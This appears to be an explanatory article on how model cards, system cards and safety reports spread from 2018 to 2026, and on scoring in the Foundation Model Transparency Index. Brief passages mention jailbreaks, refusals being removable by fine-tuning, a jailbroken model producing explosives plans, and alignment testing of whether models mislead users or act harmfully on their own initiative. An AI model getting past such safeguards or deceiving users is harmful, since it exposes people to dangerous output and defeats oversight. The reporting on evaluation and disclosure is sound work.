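# How Model Documentation Has Spread Beyond the Frontier AI Labs

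## What model cards, system cards and safety reports contain

Model documentation is the information that AI developers publish about a model's purpose, training data, test results and the harm it could cause. The most common form is the model card, a short structured document on one model's intended uses, training, test results and limits. Some companies also publish system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages and also cover safety tests and safeguards. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the model card in 2018, and a few leading companies developed the longer formats. Other companies, universities and hobbyists have since adopted these formats to very different degrees.

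Many of these documents now cover foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots. These are large models trained on broad data that people adapt to many uses. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access. Others release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, whether or not the data and code are public. Whoever downloads it can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), compress it, or merge it with another model. The result is a derivative model, and the original is its base model. People depend more on documentation when a model is released this way, because those running it may never deal with the company that made it.

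### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. It argued that people adopting a model had no way to learn about its systematic errors beforehand. In a leading example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers only later measured how much worse such systems did on darker-skinned women. Because an overall accuracy figure can hide this kind of error, the paper's main proposal was to report test results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups such as older men.

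The proposed card has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled them in for a model that detects smiles in photographs of faces:

| Section | What it holds | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Uses and users in mind, and uses out of scope | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
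| Factors | Groups, instruments and conditions that may change performance | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and why the developer chose them | Four error rates, such as false positives |
| Evaluation data | Datasets behind the test results | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | Datasets behind the model, where the developer can share them | The training portion of CelebA |
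| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and by combination of groups | Error rates by age and gender, with confidence intervals |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything left over | No labels for race or skin type; gender only as male or not male |

The results by group showed that when the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong far more often than for any other group. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a varied public. They were less demanding about training data, accepting that a company might be unable to share it, and they said developers did not have to reveal proprietary techniques in the card. A company could therefore fill in every heading and still disclose little about how it built the model.

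### Neighbouring documents

A datasheet documents a dataset in roughly the way a model card documents a model, and Mitchell and colleagues meant the two to be used together. Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing AI models, calls its equivalent a dataset card. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* recommends that each card describe the data's contents and any biases in them.

A system card describes a deployed AI system, meaning the model and the parts of the product around it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists two such parts: fixed instructions that restate the company's safety policy to the model, and filters that screen what users send. A description of the model alone would omit both. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) makes this argument on behalf of organisations that build on other people's models, and credits Meta with formalising the idea as "System-Level Transparency".

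A safety report is any published account of the risk tests run on a model and their results. The most serious of these tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer may include a safety report in a card, publish it separately, or do both. Thinking Machines Lab did both for an open-weight model. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) covers safety testing in four paragraphs, and a separate essay, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, lists the four outside organisations that tested the model and what each looked for.

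A safety framework, published earlier in the process, sets out which risks a company tests for and what it commits to do if a model crosses a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company then reports in a system card how it applied its framework to a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the company found it hard to be sure whether the model had crossed that threshold, and applied the corresponding protections anyway. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess all its models together, whereas a system card covers one new model and how it changes that overall assessment.

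Technical reports are closer to research papers. According to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, they usually contain training descriptions, architecture summaries, benchmark tables and comparative scores. Even a long report can omit risk entirely.

The last two documents are the licence, which grants the legal right to use, change and pass on a model, and the acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer permits and forbids. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, treat card, policy and licence as three layers that people often lump together as "transparency". The card provides information, the policy sets norms, and the licence is legally binding. On their reading, a use policy generally has no legal force unless the licence incorporates it, and Apache 2.0, a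 common open-source licence, grants rights too broad to accommodate one.

Inkling's card gives the licence as Apache 2.0, but Thinking Machines Lab also issued a use policy that covers the weights. A user commenting on the company's Hugging Face page objected that the two are incompatible. Another account has posted a copy of the model under the title *Inkling*, with a bare card that gives the name, licence and source. In it, the operator declares no restrictions beyond Apache's.

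### One model, three documents

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, in August 2025, and other companies that offer it have written their own descriptions. Accenture's *openai/gpt-oss-120b*, part of the consulting firm's documentation for its AI platform, is the least detailed of the three compared here. It gives the developer, release month, languages, licence and an outline of the architecture. It also notes that the model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, which may be all the information a programmer needs.

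NVIDIA's model card for *gpt-oss-120b* is fuller, with set fields for compatible chips, software, version, and the training, testing and evaluation data. But NVIDIA entered "Undisclosed" in the fields for how the training data was collected and labelled.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture layer by layer and gives the 2.1 million hours of chip time that training took, along with scores on more than a dozen benchmarks. OpenAI also reports that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data and tested the model against the safety thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to test what an attacker could do. Its internal safety group concluded that even these versions fell short of the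 "High" threshold. Only the developer could have supplied most of this information, because a company that merely hosts a model has not seen how it was trained.

OpenAI's document for gpt-oss is essentially a system card. The company chose to call it a model card because other people will build the systems in which gpt-oss runs and will decide for themselves how to keep those systems safe.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows the same contrast, with the short document called a model card and the long one a system card, as is usual. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to the model. Its model card, *Claude Sonnet 5*, lists the launch date, how much text the model can take in, the identifiers programmers need, and availability in more than thirty regions. Anthropic's system card for the same model is about 145 pages long. About thirty of those pages hold capability scores, and about as many deal with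 alignment, which here covers whether the model misleads users or does harmful things on its own initiative. Other pages deal with weapons, cyberattacks, child safety and hijacked agents. The system card for the stronger Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

Titles are a poor guide to contents, so counting each type of document by title will give wrong totals. The document that xAI calls a model card mostly describes tests for abuse, worrying tendencies and dual-use capabilities, which makes it a short safety report. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the company's running list of such publications, includes model cards, system cards and addenda together.

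### How a card works on Hugging Face

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history of changes, as Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues explain in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023). The model card is the README.md file in that folder, and the site displays it as the model's front page. Several people can edit the file at any time, so a card may look quite different a year after release.

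The file has two parts. At the top is a header in YAML, a plain-text format that software can read. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* gives the header of CamemBERT, a French language model, as an example:

```
---
language: fr
license: mit
datasets:
- oscar
---
```

According to Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*, the site uses these fields in its search filters and to show the licence and datasets on the model's page. Another field, `base_model`, records which model a derivative came from. The site uses it to link the two, and infers whether the derivative is a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on to the weights), a compressed copy or a merger of models. Many software libraries fill in parts of the header automatically at upload, so a completed field doesn't necessarily mean that anyone considered its contents.

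Free text follows the header. Hugging Face asks uploaders to describe the model, its intended uses and its limits, including biases and ethical considerations, along with its training settings, datasets and test results. According to the Hugging Face course, a model card is not required for publishing, and uploaders may leave sections out. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, note that the site labels whatever the README contains "Model Card" without checking it. Chae and colleagues add that the template's sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional and often thin.

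The site also supplies code for running a model, as on Inkling's page, so a visitor may find working instructions even where the uploader has written almost nothing. A model card on Hugging Face can therefore be anything from a few lines of header to a document like OpenAI's.

### Frontier labs and follower developers

The frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies that make the strongest public models. A follower developer is any other developer that releases models, from large companies such as Meta, Alibaba and IBM to individuals who upload a fine-tuned model. The term describes a developer's place in the field and does not imply imitation, as Meta's part in the history of the system card shows. It also does not mean "open-weight", since OpenAI and Google release open-weight models too.

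Meta and xAI are hard to classify as either leading developers or followers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviews them alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as leading developers, but counting them as followers can change the result of a comparison. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models for safety-related terms and found them more densely in Meta's and Google's cards than in those for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. On that measure, counting Meta as a follower makes the followers' documentation look better and narrows the gap.

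### What documentation is for

The most basic purpose of these documents is to tell users what they are adopting. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind programmers choosing between models, organisations deciding whether to use one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions who might want to seek a remedy. One document is unlikely to serve them all. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that some readers care about the model, others about the whole system, and others about the company.

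Documentation also lets outsiders see which risk tests a developer ran and which it did not. Anthropic states that it ran only automated chemical and biological tests on Claude Sonnet 5. It held no sessions in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and no uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Its stated reason was that the model did not go beyond the abilities of models it had already assessed. Because Anthropic disclosed this, readers can dispute its reasoning. When a developer publishes nothing about a test, outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped the test or kept the result private.

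A third hope is that having to publish test results will push developers to run the tests. Mitchell and colleagues gave the example of Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic an online comment is. Some users noticed that its first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Mitchell and colleagues suggested that the team might have caught the problem earlier if model cards had been a standard part of every launch, because a table of results by group is hard to fill in without testing each group. They argued that this was plausible but did not measure the effect.

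Model documentation provides evidence about safety work but does not make a model safe by itself. Thinking Machines Lab advises people who deploy Inkling to add filters that catch harmful requests and replies, but the filters only help if deployers install them. The company also acknowledges that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model, because fine-tuning can remove them. Inkling's card reports a score of 98.6% on the safety benchmark StrongREJECT for the model as released, and that score may not hold for retrained copies.

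Most of the evidence also comes from the developer, which has the most to gain from a good result. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Claude Sonnet 5 evaluations in-house. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that any standard could soon be strict enough to prevent misleading results, and recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the card.

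## The historical record: how documentation spread from 2018 to 2026

Model cards and datasheets, their counterpart for data, both began as proposals in research papers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* with several colleagues in March 2018. She also worked on the model card paper, which Mitchell and colleagues posted that October and presented at a conference in January 2019.

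The model card paper had two worked examples, the smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. Each does a single job, and its outputs are either right or wrong, so its error rates for different groups fit on a page or two. A language model that writes code and answers medical questions has no single error rate, which is partly why later documents grew so long.

Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to become more useful as more developers wrote them, because people choosing a model could then compare candidates. But they could not require anyone to write one. The format spread because companies copied it, programmers built tools for it, and one large website made it the default.

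OpenAI was an early adopter and published model cards for its language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). By 2022, programmers could generate cards with Google's TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit or with software from Salesforce. Two US government agencies, the General Services Administration and the Census Bureau, were also collaborating on their own generator.

### Adoption by Hugging Face

Uploaders were already writing model cards for Hugging Face in 2020, and Mitchell did not join the company until 2021. Chae and colleagues write instead that Hugging Face introduced its card format after the framework's creators moved there from Google. Hugging Face first kept the cards together in its own code collection, then moved each one into the repository of the model it described. It announced the move in a notice titled *About the Model cards category*. In the same notice, it told users who wanted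 a card for somebody else's model to post a request and tag the uploader, so popular models evidently lacked cards even then.

Mitchell's move from Google had more effect on what Hugging Face asked uploaders to write. In 2022 Mitchell, Ezi Ozoani and Marissa Gerchick published Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, along with an updated template, a version of it annotated with instructions, and a web tool for filling in a card without programming. The guidebook already described model cards as standard practice at many large organisations. It aimed for a single card that could serve developers, policymakers and the people a model affects, but acknowledged that this would be difficult.

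According to Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, completing every section takes a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone who can analyse a technology's long-term effects on society, such as a lawyer, sociologist or rights advocate. One person may fill all three roles, and usually has to on a site where many uploaders work alone. A lone programmer is least prepared to write the sections on social risk.

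### Which companies followed, and when

Ozoani and colleagues listed the large language models that had cards in 2022. Besides OpenAI's, the list included Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's open model, BLOOM. BigScience was a research collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated. Other companies adopted the format over the next two years. The table gives an early document from each, though not necessarily its first. It also lists each company's models in a 2026 collection of trading cards that the newsletter Free Systems made from AI developers' documentation.

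| Developer | An early document | Models in the 2026 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | OPT-175B model card, May 2022 | Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, Muse Glimmer |
| Nvidia | Model Card++, an extended template, 2022 | None |
| Amazon | AI Service Cards, November 2022 | None |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B model card, September 2023 | Mistral Medium 3.5, Le Chaton Fat |
| xAI | Grok-1 model card, November 2023 | Grok 4.6 |
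| Cohere | Command R model card, March 2024 | None |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 model card, April 2024 | None |

These companies adopted the format in different ways. Mistral, Cohere and Microsoft released the weights of these models on Hugging Face, where a repository's front page is a card whether or not the company has a documentation policy. Mistral's first card was a few short paragraphs, including a notice that the model had no moderation mechanisms. Amazon and Nvidia adapted the idea for business customers. Amazon's first service cards covered face matching, reading identity documents and transcribing speech, and Nvidia's template added sections on bias, explainability, privacy and safety. Microsoft had been publishing its own equivalent, Transparency Notes, since 2019, so it started earlier than the date in the table.

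A company with a blank in the last column may still write cards, because Free Systems picked prominent models. Nvidia and AWS still use the format, as Nvidia's card for gpt-oss and AWS's for Claude Sonnet 5 show. The collection also includes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but an entry doesn't prove that a company wrote a full card, since one aim of the collection is to point out gaps in what developers report.

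### The growth of the system card

Meta published its first system card in February 2022, for the software that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Several models and many ordinary rules together determine the ranking, so a card for any one model would have explained little. Meta wrote the system card mainly to show users how the product worked.

OpenAI used the same title two months later for a different kind of document. Its system card for the preview of DALL-E 2, an image generator, focused on risk. It described what people might do with the system, what testers had made it produce, and which restrictions OpenAI had imposed in response. The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 followed the same plan, ran to about sixty pages, and described tests by more than fifty outside experts. In the accompanying technical report, however, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware or training data,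 citing competition and safety. OpenAI had openly described how it built GPT-2, whose card was much shorter. By 2023 the company was publishing far more about testing and less about how it had built the model.

Other leading developers made similar changes. Anthropic called its reports on Claude 2 and Claude 3 "model cards" and switched to "system card" in early 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

By September 2026 these documents had become long enough to be a research problem. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, the essay that introduced the Free Systems collection, counted about 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards, or roughly 21,600 per document. The two-page limit that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind would allow perhaps a thousand. The system cards alone averaged about 30,700 words, so the rest must have been much shorter. OpenAI's longest document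 in the set, for GPT-6 Astra, had about 28,000 words, below the system card average because Anthropic's were longer.

The contents vary as much as the length. Campsie and colleagues found some cards devoted mostly to benchmark scores and others to safety tests or the model's behaviour. Some reported dozens of measurements and others a handful. Even when two companies ran the same benchmark, they might have used different subsets of the questions, or allowed the model different tools or amounts of reasoning. A reader with two long documents may therefore have very few numbers to compare directly, although Mitchell and colleagues had promised comparison as one of the main benefits.

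The short documents of 2026 are short for different reasons. Thinking Machines Lab put much of its account of Inkling's safety in a separate essay. OpenAI explains in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) that the product's core safeguards rest on the same foundations as those for Images 1.5, so part of the account is in the older card. Judging the documents by word count would penalise both companies for publishing material elsewhere.

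Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with an extensive model card. xAI had already published shorter cards, including one for Grok 4 Fast in 2025. By their account, xAI's first detailed card came nearly three years after its first card.

### Late, missing and shortened reports in 2025

The leading companies did not follow the format consistently. In spring 2025, several of them released important models with little or no documentation, and their explanations show how much discretion companies have when documentation is voluntary.

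Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released it without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, which retells a TechCrunch interview, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said that the release was meant to gather feedback, that Google had already done safety testing, and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. That explanation did not cover Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available and had no card either. Google's most recent card, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more than a year old.

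Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, earlier than Doshi had indicated, but critics found it thin. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also set out the company's policy of publishing a detailed technical report once per model family, after general availability, and separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations at regular intervals. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that "once per model family" might mean no separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they came from.

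Two other specialists objected to the timing, according to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025). Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said Google had released so little information, weeks after launch, that it was impossible to verify whether the company was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside, of the Secure AI Project, noted that Google had last reported dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. By the time of the article, Google had also announced Gemini 2.5 Flash and said a report was "coming soon".

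The longer report on Gemini 2.5 came out in June. In August a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) says the report arrived months after the full version of the model. Google had declared the model generally available only in mid-June, so by its own definition the report was on time. By then the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for almost three months. If the purpose of a safety report is to let outsiders judge a model before many people rely on it, it makes more sense to count the delay from when the public got access, as the critics did.

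OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one. Meta published a card for Llama 4 that month, but according to Fortune it was about as brief as Google's and also drew criticism. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a card, and researchers at rival companies complained publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but nobody outside xAI could examine the results until it published a card on 20 August.

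In two of these cases, the company's duty to publish depended on a term it defined itself, "general availability" for Google and "frontier" for OpenAI. Neither company had to say it was abandoning its earlier practice, because by its own definition it was still following it. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now limit that discretion by requiring disclosures about models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

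### What peer review added to DeepSeek-R1

In one case the pressure to disclose came from a scientific journal. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with a paper that had not yet been peer-reviewed. *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on 17 September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, was one of the referees.

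In response to the referees, the DeepSeek team toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including what kinds of data it had used and how safe the model was. The supplement also disclosed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Scientific American does not attribute this disclosure to the referees, so DeepSeek may have been ready to publish the figure anyway.

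The safety report takes up about ten pages of the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It covers the following:

- DeepSeek's "risk control system", including the prompt it uses to review conversations for risk
- results on standard safety benchmarks
- results on DeepSeek's own benchmark, sorted by type of harm
- safety in different languages
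- resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals

Guo and colleagues summarise the results in the main paper, where they rate R1's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior once the risk control system is added. That system is separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the moderate version unless they build their own filter. They also acknowledge that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning could remove its protections. This information is useful to someone deciding whether to run the model, but while the safety report has headings for harmful answers and jailbreaks, it has none for a dangerous-capability evaluation for biological weapons.

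The referees also asked about training data. In early 2025 the press had reported that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. In the supplement they state that the base model's data came entirely from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as anything a publication could offer. But DeepSeek did not release the data, so outsiders cannot check the statement directly.

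Other readers were less satisfied. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on disclosure, quotes the passage on web pages and e-books but still gives DeepSeek zero for explaining how it acquired its data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* is by a writer who went on to publish a critical review of the study's methods and ethical governance. Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose more than it had volunteered, but it depended on the company choosing to submit the paper. It also came eight months after release, when R1 had already been downloaded 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American.

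### A card for a child-safety classifier

Some parts of the industry had no model cards until very recently. Online platforms search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, and by using classifiers to estimate whether a new image shows abuse. A few closed classifiers handle most of the checks on new images, and their makers had published almost nothing about how well the classifiers work.

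*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, April 2026) called on those makers to publish cards. Mitchell is the lead author of the original model card proposal, and Camille François works at ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free safety software. They described a "tragedy of first movers": the law restricts who may handle the test images, evaluation is difficult, and whoever publishes first attracts the criticism.

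On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with a model card. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first ever for a CSAM classifier. ROOST had an interest in the launch because it had worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into Coop, ROOST's free moderation software, but the card's contents support much of ROOST's praise. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of CSAM, using restricted data from past cases. The card (OpenAI, 2026) covers the data, definitions, intended uses and known limitations, and gives results by age, race and sex.

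Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test set resembles real material, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go undetected. Detection is also weaker for the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video.

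OpenAI also explains why precision, the share of flagged images that are abuse material, can differ greatly between a test set and real use. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one innocent image in a thousand. On a test set that is half abuse images, more than 99% of its flags are correct. If a platform receives ten million images and 100 of them show abuse, the classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. These figures are invented, but a platform needs this kind of calculation to decide how many human reviewers to hire.

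OpenAI's card for this classifier is closer to the 2018 proposal than its system cards are. It covers one model with one job, and its most important finding comes from separating results by group, as Mitchell and colleagues had recommended. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Mitchell and François, point out that nobody knows whether rival classifiers do better or worse, because their makers publish no cards. For now OpenAI is the only company with a documented racial gap, and the others have avoided that criticism by not publishing, which helps explain why companies hesitate to release cards.

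ROOST is trying to change that through Coop, which displays a space for a model card beside every outside detection tool, even when the tool's maker has supplied nothing. Hugging Face spread the format in much the same way, by giving every model a page for a card. Launch dates and templates show that a format has reached a company or a field, but not how completely anyone has filled it in. R1 already had a model card on Hugging Face in January 2025, eight months before DeepSeek published its safety report, so a historian who recorded only whether a card existed would have counted the model as documented from the first day.

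## Scoring companies: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company out of 100 for what it has made public about its flagship model. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT do the scoring, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the index. A disclosure counts wherever it appears, whether in a model card, a use policy or a report the company wrote for the index.

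*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies. The mean score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Most of the drop comes from changes in which companies took part, although several companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. A few follower developers disclose far more than the frontier labs, but most disclose less.

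### How the scoring works

The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about one disclosure. Wan and colleagues divide them into upstream, model and downstream indicators.

| Group | Indicators | Topics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the model (upstream) | 34 | Training data, data workers, computing power, energy, cost | The five largest sources of licensed data |
| The model itself | 30 | Design, access, abilities, risks, safeguards, release | Risk tests run before release, with results published at release |
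| Use of the model (downstream) | 36 | Users, monitoring, use policies, accountability | Monthly users of the company's main products |

The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025. Those that agreed to take part chose a flagship model in consultation with the team, then had four to six weeks to write a report covering all 100 indicators. Seven submitted one. The team wrote reports for six more companies that it considered too important to leave out, using only what those companies had published. An AI agent helped search for this material. On average, it found material that people had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed material that people had found on eight. People checked its findings and decided every score.

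Two team members scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. Every company, including those that had not written a report, then received its draft scores and had a week to make a first reply. Many companies used this round to add or clarify information, which raised scores by 9.71 points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, gained 19 points, rising from 47 to 66.

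### How one answer earns a point

One indicator covers the amount of computation in the model's final training run. To earn the point, a company must give a figure in a suitable unit, usually floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic), and explain how it arrived at that figure. IBM's answer, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, concerns Granite 3.0 8B, a small open-weight language model. IBM measured how much arithmetic a chip did in an hour and multiplied that by the length of the run in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour):

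6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per chip-hour × 832,102 chip-hours ≈ 5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs

IBM got the point. AI21's answer, in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, was "Not Disclosed", and it got zero. There are no half points.

IBM used the same chip-hours to estimate the run's energy use, 757 megawatt-hours, and from that its carbon emissions and water use. It earned a point for each estimate. A company that keeps its chip-hours secret can lose all four points, so a single decision not to disclose may explain a small gap between two companies' scores.

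The scorers check whether a company has published a figure, but the figure may still be wrong. IBM also reports that it trained this model on 768 chips over 120 days. If every chip had run throughout, the total would be 2.2 million chip-hours, more than two and a half times the number in its calculation. The chips may have been idle or doing other work for much of that time. IBM's answers don't explain the difference, but it still received the points for hardware and duration.

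Companies can also earn points by stating that they have nothing to disclose. IBM states that it acquired no new human-made data for Granite, which satisfied three indicators: the sources of such data, instructions to workers, and workers' pay and protections. It also states that it does not train on its customers' prompts, which satisfied two more.

The index also accepts some contractual secrecy. AI21 wrote that its contracts forbid it to name its data suppliers or reveal what it pays them, and it gave this answer for two indicators. It scored zero for the suppliers' names and one for their payment, because only the payment indicator gives credit when a contract forbids disclosure.

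A company can therefore earn a point without fully meeting its label. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' summary of the results, describes IBM as the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. But the rules require nothing for datasets a company made in-house, and some of IBM's are private, so an outsider could rebuild much of Granite's training data but not all of it.

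### The three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Mean | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team's search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; the team's own reports on six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition, so a change in indicators can't explain that year's rise in scores. However, the team now asked companies to write reports and let them include information they had never published. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators. This benefited the public, but companies disclosed much of it because researchers asked for it, so it doesn't show that their ordinary documents had improved.

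Six companies appear in all three editions, and their order has nearly reversed. Meta and OpenAI led them in 2023, with 54 and 48 points, and came last in 2025, with 31 and 35. AI21 rose from 25 to 66 and Amazon from 12 to 39, while Google moved by one point.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, still showed the December 2025 edition in late July 2026, and there seems to be no newer one. The scores cover models that were current in May 2025. For example, xAI's score is for Grok 3 and does not reflect the cards xAI has published for later models.

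### The 2025 results

| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 | −6 |
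| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 | New |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 | New |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 | New |

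Companies disclose least about what goes into a model. The average company earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, 13.8 of the 30 for the model itself and 17.8 of the 36 for its use. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, meaning its size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can see or replicate it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on this topic. Only IBM named the suppliers of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals by other companies. Ten companies gave no figures for energy, carbon or water. Only IBM and Writer stated what their models cost to build, roughly $10 million and $7–8 million respectively.

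Companies disclose almost as little about what happens after release. None gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic came closest to describing the kinds of use, with an analysis of a million consumer conversations.

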